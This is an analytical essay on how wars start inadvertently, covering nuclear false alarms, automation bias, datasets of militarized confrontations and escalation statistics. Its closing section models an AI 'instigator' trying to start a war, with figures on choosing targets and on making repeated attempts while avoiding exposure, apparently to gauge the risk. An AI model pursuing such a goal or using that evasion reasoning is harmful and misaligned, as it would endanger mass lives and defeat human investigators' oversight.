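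Barry Posen's *Inadvertent Escalation* (1991) describes how a conventional war could become nuclear even if neither side wants it to. An air force that bombs radars to protect its pilots may also leave the enemy unable to detect a nuclear attack. A navy that hunts submarines may sink some that carry nuclear missiles. As the enemy loses the forces it needs to retaliate, its leaders may conclude that a nuclear strike is coming and that they must use their remaining nuclear weapons. Horowitz adds in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026) that the danger is greater where conventional and nuclear forces share command systems.

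In Schram's model in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, a state's conventional forces affect the nuclear risk partly by changing how long a war lasts. For example, if each week of fighting carried a 1% risk of nuclear use, the total risk would be about 4% in a four-week war and 26% in a thirty-week one.

Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993) challenges the assumption that leaders control their own weapons. Arms Control Wonk's *Organizations, Accidents, and Nuclear Weapons* (2010) recounts one of his cases. When American forces went on alert over Cuba in October 1962, a missile at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California was ready for a test launch. The base fitted its other missiles with nuclear warheads but fired the test missile on schedule, although Soviet observers might have mistaken it for the start of an attack. The post also describes the Soviet submarine B-59, which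 American ships were forcing to the surface with depth charges. Three officers voted on whether to fire a nuclear torpedo, and one, Vasili Arkhipov, refused.

Katzenstein (2025), in *The Missiles of 1962*, describes the power to act in the Cuban missile crisis as dispersed across many layers of the US and Soviet militaries. Blair (1993), in *The logic of accidental nuclear war*, found similar problems throughout the Cold War. Both superpowers feared losing their command posts in a first strike, so they planned to launch on warning and tended to delegate authority. These arrangements made it less certain that using nuclear weapons would require a leader's permission, though Blair thought the Soviet system was generally more tightly controlled.

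These dangers all passed, so they show what could go wrong but not how often it would. Lin-Greenberg takes the outcome in 1962 as evidence of restraint, while the historian Martin Sherwin, whose book Ambinder reviews in *Saved By Accident*, attributes it to luck. Both explanations can be right, since Kennedy's restraint could not have prevented a torpedo launch.

### A chosen war can rest on an error

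Howard wrote that starting a war is "almost by definition" a deliberate act. To the extent that this is a definition, no evidence could count against it. Suppose a president orders a nuclear strike in reply to an attack that never happened. On Howard's view, the war is deliberate because the president decided to strike. The New York Review of Books once described such a war as accidental only in the sense that neither side wanted it. Both descriptions fit this event, which is an inadvertent war.

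According to a Hoover Institution review of Blainey's book, he thought that miscalculation describes wars without explaining them, because at least one side misjudges its bargaining power before every war. Lebow, who found miscalculation in most uses of force since 1945, thinks it explains a good deal. In his cases, leaders often had the information they needed but ignored it, and many planned only for the first stage of the fighting. If he is right, better communication between rivals would prevent fewer wars than one might hope.

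The two sides also measure success differently. Lindley (2001), in *Is War Rational?*, cites a count in which the states that started wars won 42 of 58, which suggests that they usually calculated well. Lebow finds that in wars involving great and rising powers since 1648, initiators won about half and achieved their political aims in about a quarter. Neither figure proves how well initiators calculated, because a sensible gamble can fail. Kapitonenko argues that most so-called mistaken wars were risky strategies that turned out badly.

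Lindley suggests asking whether the war was at least a reasonable bet and whether it would have happened without the error. Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor shows how hard these questions are to answer. In 1941 Japanese leaders formally reconsidered their whole policy, including whether they could win a war with the United States, which looks like careful calculation. But the army would not discuss withdrawing from China, and without a withdrawal, conflict was probably unavoidable. The attack was not accidental, whether the army had good strategic reasons for its position or was misled by its own nationalism.

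Lindley's second question matters more to an instigator than the label does. Blainey and Howard argue convincingly that wars hardly ever begin without a decision, but their evidence does much less to rule out that a false belief could lead someone to decide on war.

### What a clean record can prove

Suppose that n comparable dangers have passed without an accidental war, and that each carried the same independent risk p. The chance of such a record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the risk is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

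(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, or about −3. For small risks, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the upper bound on p is about 3/n. With 30 cases, the risk in each could be as high as about 10%, and with 300 cases, about 1%. Even a 1% risk would be alarming if such dangers were common. If ten arose each year, the chance of at least one accidental war within a decade would be 63%.

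Pottinger and Turpin cite the American bombing of China's Belgrade embassy in 1999 and the collision of a Chinese fighter with an American spy plane in 2001 as accidents that raised no serious prospect of war. Two peaceful outcomes are weak evidence, since they are compatible with a risk of war of up to 78% in each case. Their argument therefore has to rest on what the two governments wanted.

A large number of cases can also be falsely reassuring. The 1,152 moderately serious false alarms in American warning systems between 1977 and 1984 imply an upper bound of about 0.26% on the risk of war per alarm. But they all occurred within eight years, and eight years without a war are compatible with a risk of up to 31% a year. Finding more alarms in the archives would lower the bound per alarm but not the bound per year. The Soviet Union became the second nuclear power in 1949, and the 77 years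 without a nuclear war since then are compatible with a risk of almost 4% a year, which would make a nuclear war more likely than not within 20 years.

These figures are upper bounds, not estimates, and the true risk may be far lower. But the formula assumes all the cases are alike. If 299 dangers carried practically no risk and one carried a risk of one in three, the average would be only 0.11%, yet the next serious danger would carry the same one-in-three risk. Kennedy put the odds of war over Cuba at between one in three and even. That may have been too pessimistic, as Stigler (2016) allows in *The Danger of False Peril*. If there have been three crises that grave, surviving all of them is compatible with a risk of up to 63% in each.

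Secrecy makes it hard to tell which cases were serious. Blair (2014), reviewing the journalist Eric Schlosser's work on nuclear accidents, concluded that the risks were far greater than officials had admitted. Near misses are evidence about the risk of nuclear war that a count of outcomes leaves out. The cryptographer Martin Hellman compares the record of avoiding nuclear war to a coin that has landed on tails 66 times. The coin is probably weighted towards tails if it fell flat every time, but if it sometimes teetered on its edge first, we should be less confident that the next toss will also be tails.

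A nuclear war that killed everyone who studies such wars would never appear in their data, so researchers would see no such war whether the risk had been low or they had been lucky. Survival may still be some evidence of safety. A world facing 30 dangers would survive them all 97% of the time if each carried a 0.1% risk of ending it, but only 21% of the time if each carried a 5% risk. Philosophers disagree about how much people who could not have observed the other outcome can infer from this difference. This selection effect hardly affects conventional wars, which leave survivors to study them, so the historical record is much better evidence about those.

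### Two false alarms

On 9 November 1979, computers at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Fighter aircraft took off, as did the president's emergency command plane, without him on board. Officers checked directly with the warning satellites and radars, and none had detected a launch. The alarm was over within minutes. Data simulating an attack had got into the live warning system, and the Air Force later moved this kind of testing to a separate site.

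On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system called Oko reported the launch of one American missile, then four more. Relations with the United States were very bad because Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier. The officer on watch, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles and did not trust the new system, so he reported a malfunction. Ground radars later detected nothing, and the satellites had apparently registered sunlight on high clouds as missile launches.

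Horowitz thinks nuclear war could easily have followed if Petrov had trusted the machine. That may overstate Petrov's part, since he could not launch anything himself and his superiors might have waited for radar confirmation. But they could have waited only minutes, with an officer telling them the attack was real.

The American officers in 1979 could check the computers' warning against separate sensors, whereas Petrov had to rely at first on his own judgement. Three independent checks that each missed one false alarm in ten would together let through one in a thousand, but they would let through one in ten if the second and third checkers accepted the first one's verdict.

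### Automation and the time to decide

Both alarms ended because people had time to doubt the computers. Faster weapons and automated decisions could take that time away. Militaries want AI partly to act before an opponent can respond. Horowitz describes how a government that expects to lose a conventional war very quickly may plan to launch nuclear weapons on warning of an attack, or give local commanders authority in advance to use them. Leaders also rely more on snap judgement when they are hurried.

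An automated warning system would have weaknesses of its own. Developers would have to train it on simulated nuclear attacks because nobody has data on real ones, and an adversary or a third party might be able to deceive it. Governments that trusted it might employ fewer watch officers. Those who remained might be prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without looking for errors.

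This bias can cancel out the benefit of a better machine. Suppose a system produces one false alarm a year and the watch officer catches 99 in 100. A false alarm then gets past the officer about once a century. If a new system produces one false alarm every ten years, but the officer comes to trust it and catches only 80 in 100, one gets through about every 50 years.

The opposite view is that automation could give leaders more time to decide. Suppose a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive. If officers need 10 minutes to confirm the warning and a launch order takes 5 minutes to carry out, the leader has 15 minutes to decide. If an algorithm cuts confirmation to 2 minutes, the leader has 23. With a missile that arrives in 15 minutes, the leader would have 8 minutes instead of none. Tired or badly trained people also make mistakes that a machine might avoid.

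Horowitz adds that militaries want their weapons to work and dislike giving up control of them. The United States, Britain, France and China have said that they will keep AI out of key decisions about nuclear weapons. But such promises do not cover everything that shapes a decision, because a president may make the final choice based on a machine's warning that an attack is under way.

Experience with AI in nuclear systems is too limited to settle the argument. Horowitz expects the danger to change over time, because people tend to trust a new technology too much at first and may later trust it too little. He also expects governments that are confident their forces would survive a first strike to take fewer risks with automation, which fits Schelling's case for second-strike forces. The governments most likely to automate would therefore be those that already feel they cannot wait. If they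 automated, the alarms of 1979 and 1983 would be a poor guide to what might happen in the next one, because people had time to check both.

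## Deadly incidents that did not lead to war

Nobody died in the false alarms of 1979 and 1983, but governments have also stayed out of war after incidents that killed dozens or hundreds of people. An absorbed incident is a deadly or grave incident after which the states involved did not go to war. Absorbed incidents far outnumber wars, though the ratio depends on what one counts.

### How many confrontations become wars

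The political scientists Douglas Gibler and Steven Miller group related incidents into confrontations, so that a border shooting and the threats and troop movements that follow it count as one case. *Summary Statistics of the Militarized Interstate Confrontation (MIC) Data Set* (Gibler and Miller, 2023) lists 1,881 confrontations between 1816 and 2014. No soldiers died in 1,303 of them. Between 79 (low estimate) and 99 (high estimate) caused at least 1,000 military deaths, so roughly one confrontation in twenty became a war. The project's records contain about 30,000 separate events, according to *Project compiles 200 years of conflict data* (Jones, 2023).

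| What one counts | Number | Wars as a share of these |
|---|---|---|
| Single incidents | About 30,000 | About 0.3% |
| Confrontations | 1,881 | 4–5% |
| Confrontations with at least one military death | 578 | 14–17% |
| Confrontations with more than 25 military deaths | 238–310 | 32–33% |
| Confrontations with more than 100 military deaths | 149–212 | 47–53% |

The shares in the lower rows are high partly because every war passes 1, 25 and 100 deaths before it reaches 1,000. The death tolls also include deaths in the war itself, so if the first soldiers die in an invasion that a government had already decided to launch, the case still counts as a deadly confrontation that became a war. For an instigator, the relevant share is how often war follows a first death that was not part of an invasion, and that must be lower than 14–17%.

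Most deadly confrontations were small. Between 1 and 25 people died in 340 of them by the low fatality estimates, and in 268 by the high estimates. The International Conflict Data Project's *Do Not Select on Fatal Conflicts!* puts the number at more than 270 and says the vast majority carried little risk of escalation. In 1931, for example, a Greek soldier crossed the border to tell Bulgarian soldiers that some mules had wandered over it. The Bulgarians misunderstood and shot him, which started a firefight. In 1965 a stray herd of sheep led to a clash in which two Turks died fighting Syrian forces. In 1992 Peruvian fighter planes fired on an American transport plane that had apparently left its flight path, and one crew member fell to his death.

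Deaths are also a poor guide to danger because some very grave crises caused none. The essay's examples include the Sudetenland crisis of 1938, the Berlin blockade and the Cuban missile crisis, though the last does not quite fit because a Soviet missile killed the pilot of an American spy plane. The death tolls also exclude civilians, so a confrontation over the destruction of an airliner may be recorded as causing no deaths.

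### Arguments over what to count

Gibler and Miller (2024) began by correcting an older dataset, the Correlates of War Project's *Militarized Interstate Disputes (v5.0)*, which covers the same years and also records threats, displays and uses of force. In *The Militarized Interstate Confrontation Dataset, 1816-2014*, they say they fixed thousands of errors and found 108 new conflicts. By 2007, the Correlates of War Project had investigated nearly 150 disputes that various scholars had queried. It changed 74 and attributed most of the remaining queries to misreadings of its rules.

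Some of these disagreements affect the measured rate of escalation. In the older data, a dispute may consist of one state seizing a foreign fishing boat and the boat's government protesting. Gibler and Miller put such cases in a separate file because no state used force against another. They also set aside cases in which countries declared war on Germany or its allies late in the Second World War, mainly so that they could join the United Nations. If they added 400 harmless cases like these to their 1,881, the share that became wars would fall from 4.2% to 3.5% on the low estimates, although states would have behaved no differently.

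Missing data can also lead researchers to overlook wars. The older dataset has no death toll for more than 280 disputes, and researchers often drop these disputes. The International Conflict Data Project found that nearly 40 of them had at least 100 deaths and 11 were wars, so dropping them all would remove roughly one war in eight.

Other practices instead increase the number of disputes that appear to end in war. According to the International Conflict Data Project's *The Militarized Interstate Confrontation (MIC) Codebook* (2023), the older data count Germany's conflict with Belgium in 1939 and 1940 twice, once as a separate dispute and again as part of the Second World War.

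The two projects also disagree about who started the shooting. Gibler and Miller call an exchange of fire an attack if they can tell who began it and a clash if they cannot. The most serious act was an attack in 415 confrontations and a clash in 464. So in more than half of these cases, the coders could not establish who had started at least one of the exchanges, even though they had decades of hindsight and about 35,000 historical sources, while governments usually have to decide how to respond within days.

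For the same reason, it is hard to measure how often states respond to force with force. The older dataset has a variable for this, but Gibler and Miller dropped it. The variable recorded no response when soldiers fought off a surprise ambush and killed their attackers, but automatically recorded one if nobody knew who had started the same fight.

### Crises and near crises

The International Crisis Behavior project, a different group of researchers, defines crises by what leaders perceive. Under its definition, a government is in a crisis when it sees a threat to its basic values, has limited time to respond, and thinks that fighting has become more likely. Iakhnis and James (2019), in *Near crises in world politics*, found 86 "near crises" between 1918 and 2015 that met only the first two conditions, and compared them with 470 crises.

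A violent act set off 22% of the near crises and 46% of the crises. These figures imply that about 92% of violent triggers led to a full crisis, compared with 79% of other triggers. Both percentages are probably too high, because milder events should be more common than serious ones, and Iakhnis and James admit they probably missed some near crises that newspapers gave little coverage.

An incident can kill many people without producing a crisis in this sense. The Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, killing 269 people, and the United States shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290. Both incidents are listed as near crises. Even full crises seldom lead to war. In the statistical model that Iakhnis and James use, an otherwise typical crisis has a 3.9% chance of becoming a full-scale war, or 8.1% if it takes place in the Middle East.

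In *Escalation Management in the Early Stages of International Crisis* (2024), Beardsley, Wilkenfeld and colleagues recorded whether the challenger's opening act, the defender's response and the challenger's next move were violent in 300 crises from 1963 to 2019. They found that restraint worked less well when the state showing it was known to have a lot at stake, the opposite of what they had expected. States were also more likely to answer violence with violence when the stakes were low, meaning that leaders did not fear grave damage or the destruction of their state.

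Beardsley and colleagues suggest that leaders shoot back more readily when they are confident that the fighting will stay small, and hesitate when a great deal is at stake because the next step could be disastrous. The researchers call this explanation speculative because they devised it after seeing the results. They confirmed only five of the 18 predictions they tested. Two of the five fit what Snyder wrote about entrapment: both defenders and challengers were more likely to answer restraint with restraint if they had an ally with many other allies to protect.

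They do not report how often violence met violence overall. But in 36 of the 300 crises, leaders saw little threat and all three moves were violent, so at least 12% of the crises had three violent moves in a row. These cases include exchanges of fire between India and Pakistan in 2014 and between Afghanistan and Pakistan in 2016, which most people would call border clashes. If the speculative finding is right, an instigator would find it harder to provoke return fire in quarrels that might grow into a war than in quarrels that are unlikely to.

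### Doubt about who was responsible

On 15 November 2022, during a large Russian missile attack on Ukraine, an explosion killed two men in Przewodów, a Polish village near the Ukrainian border. News reports soon cited an American official who said Russian missiles had hit Poland, a NATO member, and Ukraine's president blamed Russia. Poland put some of its forces on higher alert but did not retaliate. Within hours, President Biden said the missile's path made a launch from Russia unlikely. The next day, Poland and NATO said a stray Ukrainian air defence missile had probably caused the explosion.

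For a few hours, many people wrongly believed that a Russian missile had killed citizens of a NATO country. The belief did little harm because the alliance could track the missile and its leaders wanted to know what had happened before they acted. Even if the missile had been Russian, they might have treated it as an accident.

On 26 March 2010, the South Korean warship *Cheonan* sank near the disputed sea border with North Korea, and 46 sailors died. An international team took almost two months to conclude that a North Korean torpedo had sunk the ship. North Korea denied it, and China and Russia did not accept the finding. South Korea cut off most trade with the North and took the case to the UN Security Council. A military strike so long after the sinking would have looked more like a new attack than self-defence. The South also had to consider the North's artillery, which can reach Seoul.

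### Apologies, compensation and private messages

When the culprit is known, an apology can give the injured government a reason not to escalate. On 8 June 1967, during the Six-Day War, Israeli aircraft and torpedo boats attacked the USS *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship off the Sinai coast, and killed 34 of its crew. Israel quickly apologised, said it had mistaken the ship for an Egyptian one, and later paid about $13 million in compensation. Many survivors never believed the explanation, and neither did the American secretary of state, Dean Rusk. The apology still worked because the American government did not want to fall out with Israel and needed only an explanation it could publicly accept.

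The attack could have caused trouble with the Soviet Union, which was watching the war closely when American carriers launched aircraft to help the ship. President Johnson used the hotline to Moscow to explain why the aircraft were in the air.

The apology may also come months later. On 24 November 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian bomber that it said had been in Turkish airspace for 17 seconds. Russia denied that the plane had left Syria. Syrian rebels killed one of the pilots as he parachuted down, and a Russian marine died in the rescue attempt. Beardsley and colleagues count the case as a failure of deterrence, because Turkey met a brief, non-violent intrusion with violence. But Russia did not use force against Turkey in response, since Turkey's NATO membership made any fighting far more dangerous. It restricted trade and tourism and moved advanced air defence missiles into Syria. In June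 2016, after intermediaries privately negotiated the wording, President Erdoğan sent a letter that the Kremlin called an apology and Turkish officials called an expression of regret. Russia began to lift its sanctions soon afterwards.

Good communication helps, but some incidents have not led to war even without it. On 9 March 2022 India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile that flew more than 100 kilometres into Pakistan and damaged property but killed nobody. India said nothing publicly for two days, then expressed regret and blamed a technical malfunction. It later dismissed three air force officers. Pakistan asked for a joint investigation and did not get one, but it did not retaliate. After the explosion in Przewodów, the most senior American general tried to call his Russian counterpart and could not get through. Either case might have been more dangerous if the missile had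 killed many people or the two sides had already been on high alert.

### Retaliation that stops short of war

On 15 April 1969, North Korean fighters shot down an American EC-121 reconnaissance plane over the Sea of Japan, killing all 31 people on board. North Korea publicly celebrated the attack and made no attempt to excuse it. President Nixon, in office for less than three months, considered bombing a North Korean airfield. His secretaries of state and defense opposed this, and the United States was already fighting in Vietnam. Nixon instead sent a large naval force to the area and resumed the flights with fighter escorts.

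The Soviet Union at first denied knowing what had happened to the Korean airliner it shot down in September 1983, then claimed the plane had been spying. President Reagan called the attack a massacre, but American officials soon had reason to think that Soviet air defences had confused the airliner with an American reconnaissance plane in the area earlier. Reagan demanded compensation, kept the Soviet airline Aeroflot out of the United States, and sent his negotiators back to the arms control talks in Geneva.

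The Galwan clash of 15 June 2020 killed at least 24 soldiers, but neither side fired a shot. Indian and Chinese troops fought at night with clubs and stones on their disputed Himalayan border, where earlier agreements restrict the use of firearms. Twenty Indians died. China took eight months to acknowledge four deaths, and the delay probably reduced public pressure to respond. India banned dozens of Chinese apps and sent more troops to the border. Prime Minister Modi also said that nobody had intruded into Indian territory, which made it easier for India to avoid fighting over territory. Army commanders continued the talks they had begun before the clash, and the two sides pulled back in stages over the next four years.

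In all these cases, leaders on both sides apparently preferred peace. This makes it hard to tell how much an apology or a shortage of evidence helped prevent war, because leaders who do not want a war will look for reasons to avoid one. The EC-121 case suggests that their reluctance matters most. The culprit was certain, the act was deliberate and nobody apologised, but no war followed. In terms of the bargaining model, the shooting gave Nixon a grievance but did not make a second Asian war any less burdensome. An apology or a shortage of evidence probably matters more when leaders are undecided, or when the public would not forgive restraint without an excuse.

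### Incidents since 2025

On the night of 9 September 2025, about 20 Russian drones entered Poland. NATO aircraft shot down several of them, and nobody died. Russia said it had not meant to hit anything in Poland, and Belarus said electronic jamming had sent some of the drones off course. Polish leaders denied that it was a mistake. Poland asked for talks under Article 4 of the NATO treaty, which lets a member consult its allies when it feels threatened, and the alliance sent more aircraft to its eastern border. Later that month, Estonia also asked for Article 4 talks after three Russian fighter jets spent 12 minutes in its airspace.

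A year later the incidents had become more serious. On 15 September 2026 NATO fighters shot down a drone carrying explosives over Lithuania, according to ABC News' *NATO jets shoot down drone over Lithuania and Russian ship fires flares* (2026). The drone had probably come from Belarus and had flown over Lithuania for about half an hour. The Lithuanian authorities would not say whose it was until they had investigated. They had reason to be careful, because in May a NATO jet had shot down a stray Ukrainian drone over Estonia. Also on 15 September, Denmark said that a Russian frigate had fired flares at one of its helicopters. Two days earlier, a Russian drone had hit a railway line in Ukraine near the Polish border, shortly after senior foreign officials had passed through. NATO's secretary-general promised stronger defences in the east, and Denmark summoned the Russian ambassador, who accused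 the helicopter of provoking the ship.

That same day, an Indian and a Pakistani navy ship collided in the northern Arabian Sea, in the first direct military encounter between the two countries since the fighting of May 2025. According to the Straits Times' *India, Pakistan trade blame and protests over navy collision* (2026), India said that the Pakistani ship had approached its warship at high speed during routine surveillance, while Pakistan said that the Indian ship had manoeuvred aggressively near a Pakistani naval exercise. India said there was no major damage. Each government summoned the other's senior diplomat to protest, and three days after the collision the dispute was still verbal. Hindustan Times' *Same old stalling as expected* (2026) reported that India's foreign ministry had accused Pakistan of "the same old stalling".

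Hussain (2026), in *India-Pakistan Navy Ship Collision Sparks Alarm over Unintended Escalation*, points out that neither government had released video or tracking data. A 1991 agreement requires their warships to stay three nautical miles apart, but it does not specify how they should manoeuvre or who should investigate a collision. A retired Pakistani admiral told Hussain that the two navies have no hotline and nothing like the 1972 US-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea. Even so, the precedent is reassuring. When two of their frigates touched in the Gulf of Aden in 2011, each side blamed the other, but the row faded within weeks.

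### Does anger build up?

A count of deadly incidents that did not lead to war may understate the danger, because it leaves out their later effects. Rivals may remember an incident, and a government that held back once may feel less able to do so again.

South Korea's experience in 2010 supports this objection. Eight months after the *Cheonan* sank, North Korea shelled the island of Yeonpyeong and killed two marines and two civilians. The second attack killed far fewer people than the first, but this time South Korea fired back. Robert Gates, by then the American defense secretary, later wrote that South Korea's original plans for retaliation were disproportionately aggressive and that American officials spent days urging restraint. South Korea's new defense minister promised air strikes if the North attacked again. India also showed restraint after the Mumbai attack of 2008 but launched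 missile strikes in 2025.

A deadly incident that does not lead to war can still make a later, unrelated alarm more dangerous. If Petrov had reported the false warning of September 1983 as genuine, Soviet leaders would have had to judge it in the tense weeks after their forces shot down a Korean airliner.

A record of peaceful outcomes is weak evidence about whether the risk of war is growing. Suppose the first incident between two rivals carries a 1% risk of war, the second 2%, and so on up to 10% for the tenth. The chance that they get through all ten without war is 57%, the same as if every incident carried a 5.5% risk. Someone who saw only ten peaceful outcomes could not tell whether the risk was rising or constant, but the eleventh incident would be twice as dangerous if it was rising.

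The statistical evidence is compatible with a build-up but does not prove one. In Iakhnis and James's data, 58% of crises took place within a long-running conflict, compared with 34% of near crises. Rivals who have clashed before may be angrier, as the objection holds, but they may also be fighting over something important, which would explain both the earlier clashes and the later crisis. The United States and Japan went to war within four years after Japanese aircraft sank the *Panay* in 1937, but the sinking played little part. By then the two countries were in conflict over China and Japan's access to oil.

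Rivals can also learn from repeated incidents how to avoid more of them. American and Soviet ships harassed and bumped each other for years before the two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in 1972. India and China reached a new arrangement on border patrols in 2024, four years after the deadly clash at Galwan.

On NATO's eastern border, frequent incidents seem to have raised the threshold for a formal response. *Війна Росії з НАТО може спалахнути випадково через невдалу російську провокацію* (Шендеровський, 2026), a Ukrainian summary of a CNN analysis, cites a European diplomat who said that events which would have led to Article 4 talks a few months earlier now happened almost daily. The higher threshold could mean that the alliance has become better at absorbing incidents. It could also encourage Russia to go further, as in Jervis's deterrence model, until it does something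 that NATO will not tolerate. After the incidents in Lithuania and Denmark, the head of the European Commission said that Europe's resolve was "only growing stronger", although such a statement is easy to make.

The objection is strongest for pairs of states with a recent history of violence and an unsettled dispute. For them, the average of one war in twenty confrontations is a poor guide, and the next incident may well be more dangerous than the last. In both Korea and Kashmir, the later attack drew larger retaliation, with South Korea returning artillery fire and India striking with missiles, but neither exchange became a war. Hussain writes, however, that the fighting of May 2025 brought India and Pakistan closer to full-scale war than they had been for decades.

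## What an AI instigator would have to predict

Most deadly incidents between states do not lead to war, so an AI that wanted to start a war would have to predict which incident would. It would need to know how willing each state really was to fight, how each government would interpret the event, whether investigators would trace the act to its source, and how far any fighting would spread. A mistake about one of these can make the other predictions wrong. For example, a government that suspects an outsider will interpret the event differently, and one that expects its rival's allies to join in may decide not to fight.

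### Any war, or one in particular

The task is much easier if the instigator does not care who fights. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) uses data that list 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, about one every two years. If wars break out at random at that rate, the chance of at least one is about 41% in any given year and 93% over five years. An instigator that would accept any of these wars could often get one by doing nothing. If it did act, it would struggle to tell whether its efforts had contributed.

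A war with a particular timing and size is far less likely than war in general. Suppose two rivals have a 2% chance of going to war in a given year. The chance that they start in a chosen month is about 0.17%. If one in three such wars would be the size the instigator wants, the chance falls to about 0.06%, or one in 1,800. An AI that depended on data centres and power grids in one of the two countries would have good reason to care about the war's size.

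### Why the last step is hard to foresee

*War Is in the Error Term* (Gartzke 1999) argues that nobody can reliably predict which disputes will end in war. States adjust their demands to whatever they can both observe. If A sees that B's army has improved, A asks for less. Any public sign that reliably preceded war would lead one side to change its offer, and the sign would then stop predicting war. The factor that decides whether two states fight must therefore be something that at least one of them cannot observe.

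Gartzke argues in *War Is in the Error Term* that the conditions that lead to war must also exist among states that stay at peace. Otherwise, states would recognize which opponents were dangerous and adjust to them. The error term is the part of a statistical model that the measured variables don't explain. Gartzke thinks researchers may become quite good at anticipating crises, but will do little better than chance at predicting which crises become wars.

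Suppose A thinks B is equally likely to be soft or tough and makes the low offer, which leads to war if B is tough. A forecaster who knows only what A knows can do no better than put the risk of war at 50%. If a public sign revealed that B was tough, A would see it too and make the safe offer, so the sign would predict peace.

A later note in the same journal corrected a mistake in Gartzke's numerical proof and concluded that large samples are probably less useful for testing such theories than Gartzke had thought. Gartzke's argument may go too far, for two reasons. Observable conditions do change the odds of war, as arms races seem to do in disputes between major powers. And in Powell's model of a shift in power, both sides know everything and still fight, so an outsider who could measure the shift could foresee the war. Gartzke's limit applies best to wars caused by private information.

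### Would better private knowledge help?

An AI could escape this limit if it knew something that state A did not. For example, if it could read the secret deliberations of B's government, it could predict with certainty whether a low offer would lead to war. Gartzke's argument is about what people can predict from shared information, so it does not apply to an observer that knows more than the two states know about each other.

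This advantage would last only as long as A lacked the same knowledge. Suppose an AI can infer B's type from speeches and satellite images with 80% accuracy. If A has no such tool and makes the low offer, the risk of war is 50%, and the AI predicts the outcome correctly 80% of the time. If A has the same tool, it makes the low offer only when the tool classifies B as soft, and the overall risk of war falls to 10%. After a low offer, the AI can predict only a 20% chance of war.

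Sometimes spying cannot reveal a government's decision because the government has not made it yet. In mid-May 1967, for example, Israel's cabinet had not yet decided to attack on 5 June. An AI would have had to predict how American diplomacy would go and how that would change the balance of opinion among the ministers.

Knowing that B is tough would also not be enough for the instigator to start a war. If A intends to make the safe offer, the instigator must still persuade A to gamble.

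### How well forecasters do now

Researchers forecast violence within countries much more often than wars between them, because wars between countries are too rare to train a model on. The best-known public system, the Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS), comes from Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo. It forecasts monthly deaths in armed conflict up to three years ahead. Its organisers have also run two forecasting competitions. In the first, in 2020 and 2021, 15 teams tried to predict changes in the level of violence in Africa. In the second, teams had to give probabilities for a range of possible death tolls, because a single figure doesn't show the small risk of a catastrophe.

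Conflict forecasting systems are good at predicting that heavy fighting in a country will continue into the next month. They are much worse at predicting the first fighting in a peaceful country, because the best predictor of violence is recent violence. An instigator would mostly need to predict first outbreaks like these.

AI models have become strong general forecasters. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, tests people and AI on questions about future events. In October 2025 the institute reported that superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of prediction, scored 0.081 and the best AI model scored 0.101, where lower is better. It extrapolated that AI would catch up around November 2026. That date has passed, so it would be unwise to assume superforecasters are still better.

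Even an excellent forecaster would give many false alarms about war. Suppose that one confrontation in twenty becomes a war, roughly the historical rate, and that an AI correctly flags nine in ten of these but also flags one in ten of the rest. Only 32% of the confrontations it flags would end in war. A government can tolerate the false alarms because preparing for a war that never comes is usually worth the trouble, but an instigator that acted on every flag would waste about two attempts in three.

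RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* argues that AI's real value is in mapping the many paths a crisis might take, and that prediction is the wrong test of it. Such a map would be more useful to a government, which can prepare for several paths at once, than to an instigator, which needs events to follow one of them.

### How large a war becomes

Clauset and colleagues studied how wars escalate by comparing estimated battle deaths in each year of a conflict with those of the year before, for armed conflicts from 1946 to 2008. In civil wars, the number of deaths did not change in 44% of cases, partly because the underlying data often spread a total evenly over several years. When the number did change, it was about as likely to rise as to fall. Each further year of fighting brought roughly a 10% chance that deaths would double and a 1% chance that they would increase tenfold or more. At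 those rates, a war that lasts four years has about a 27% chance that deaths will double from one year to the next at least once.

Very large civil wars tended to calm down, but Clauset and colleagues found no such tendency in large wars between states. The evidence on wars between states is thin, because only 18 of those in the data lasted more than a year. They therefore adapted their model of civil wars to wars between states. It best matched the sizes of the 95 historical wars when they made the first year of fighting 20 times as deadly and escalation twice as fast.

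In simulations of civil wars in the United States, China, India and Nigeria, most of the death tolls for each country fell between 1,000 and 1,000,000. The range is this wide partly because the simulations ignore weapons, terrain, allies and war aims. An AI that knew about these might narrow it considerably.

But the result also conflicts with the idea that fighting settles disputes by revealing who is stronger. If that were the main process, wars should usually become less intense as the two sides learn each other's strength. Clauset and colleagues suggest that commitment problems may contribute more to escalation. If they are right, an instigator that understood both armies perfectly could still start a war that grew larger than it intended.

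### Repeated attempts

An instigator that predicts badly might make many attempts instead. Suppose each attempt has a 2% chance of starting a war, a figure invented for illustration. The chance that n attempts all fail is 0.98ⁿ, so 35 attempts give about even odds of starting at least one war.

Each attempt also risks exposure. Suppose investigators have a 5% chance of tracing any one attempt in time to prevent a war, and that tracing one ends the campaign. An attempt then starts a war with probability 0.02 × 0.95 = 0.019. The campaign ends, through war or exposure, with probability 1 − 0.98 × 0.95 = 0.069 per attempt. War therefore comes before exposure in 0.019 ÷ 0.069, or about 28%, of campaigns. The chance of making 35 attempts without exposure is 17%.

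| | Chance of war per attempt | Chance of exposure per attempt | War comes before exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original rates | 2% | 5% | 28% |
| Better choice of target | 10% | 5% | 66% |
| Acts that are harder to trace | 2% | 1% | 66% |
| Governments that check more carefully | 1% | 10% | 8% |

The ratio between the success rate and the exposure rate matters more than either rate alone. If each attempt carries a 5% risk of exposure, an instigator needs a success rate of about 5.3% per attempt to have even odds of succeeding before being exposed.

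Exposure will usually calm a crisis, because it gives both governments a common enemy and an excuse to back down. But it could also make the crisis worse, for example if the public believes the outsider is an agent of the rival state. If one exposure in ten led to war this way, the overall chance of war at the original rates would rise from 28% to 35%.

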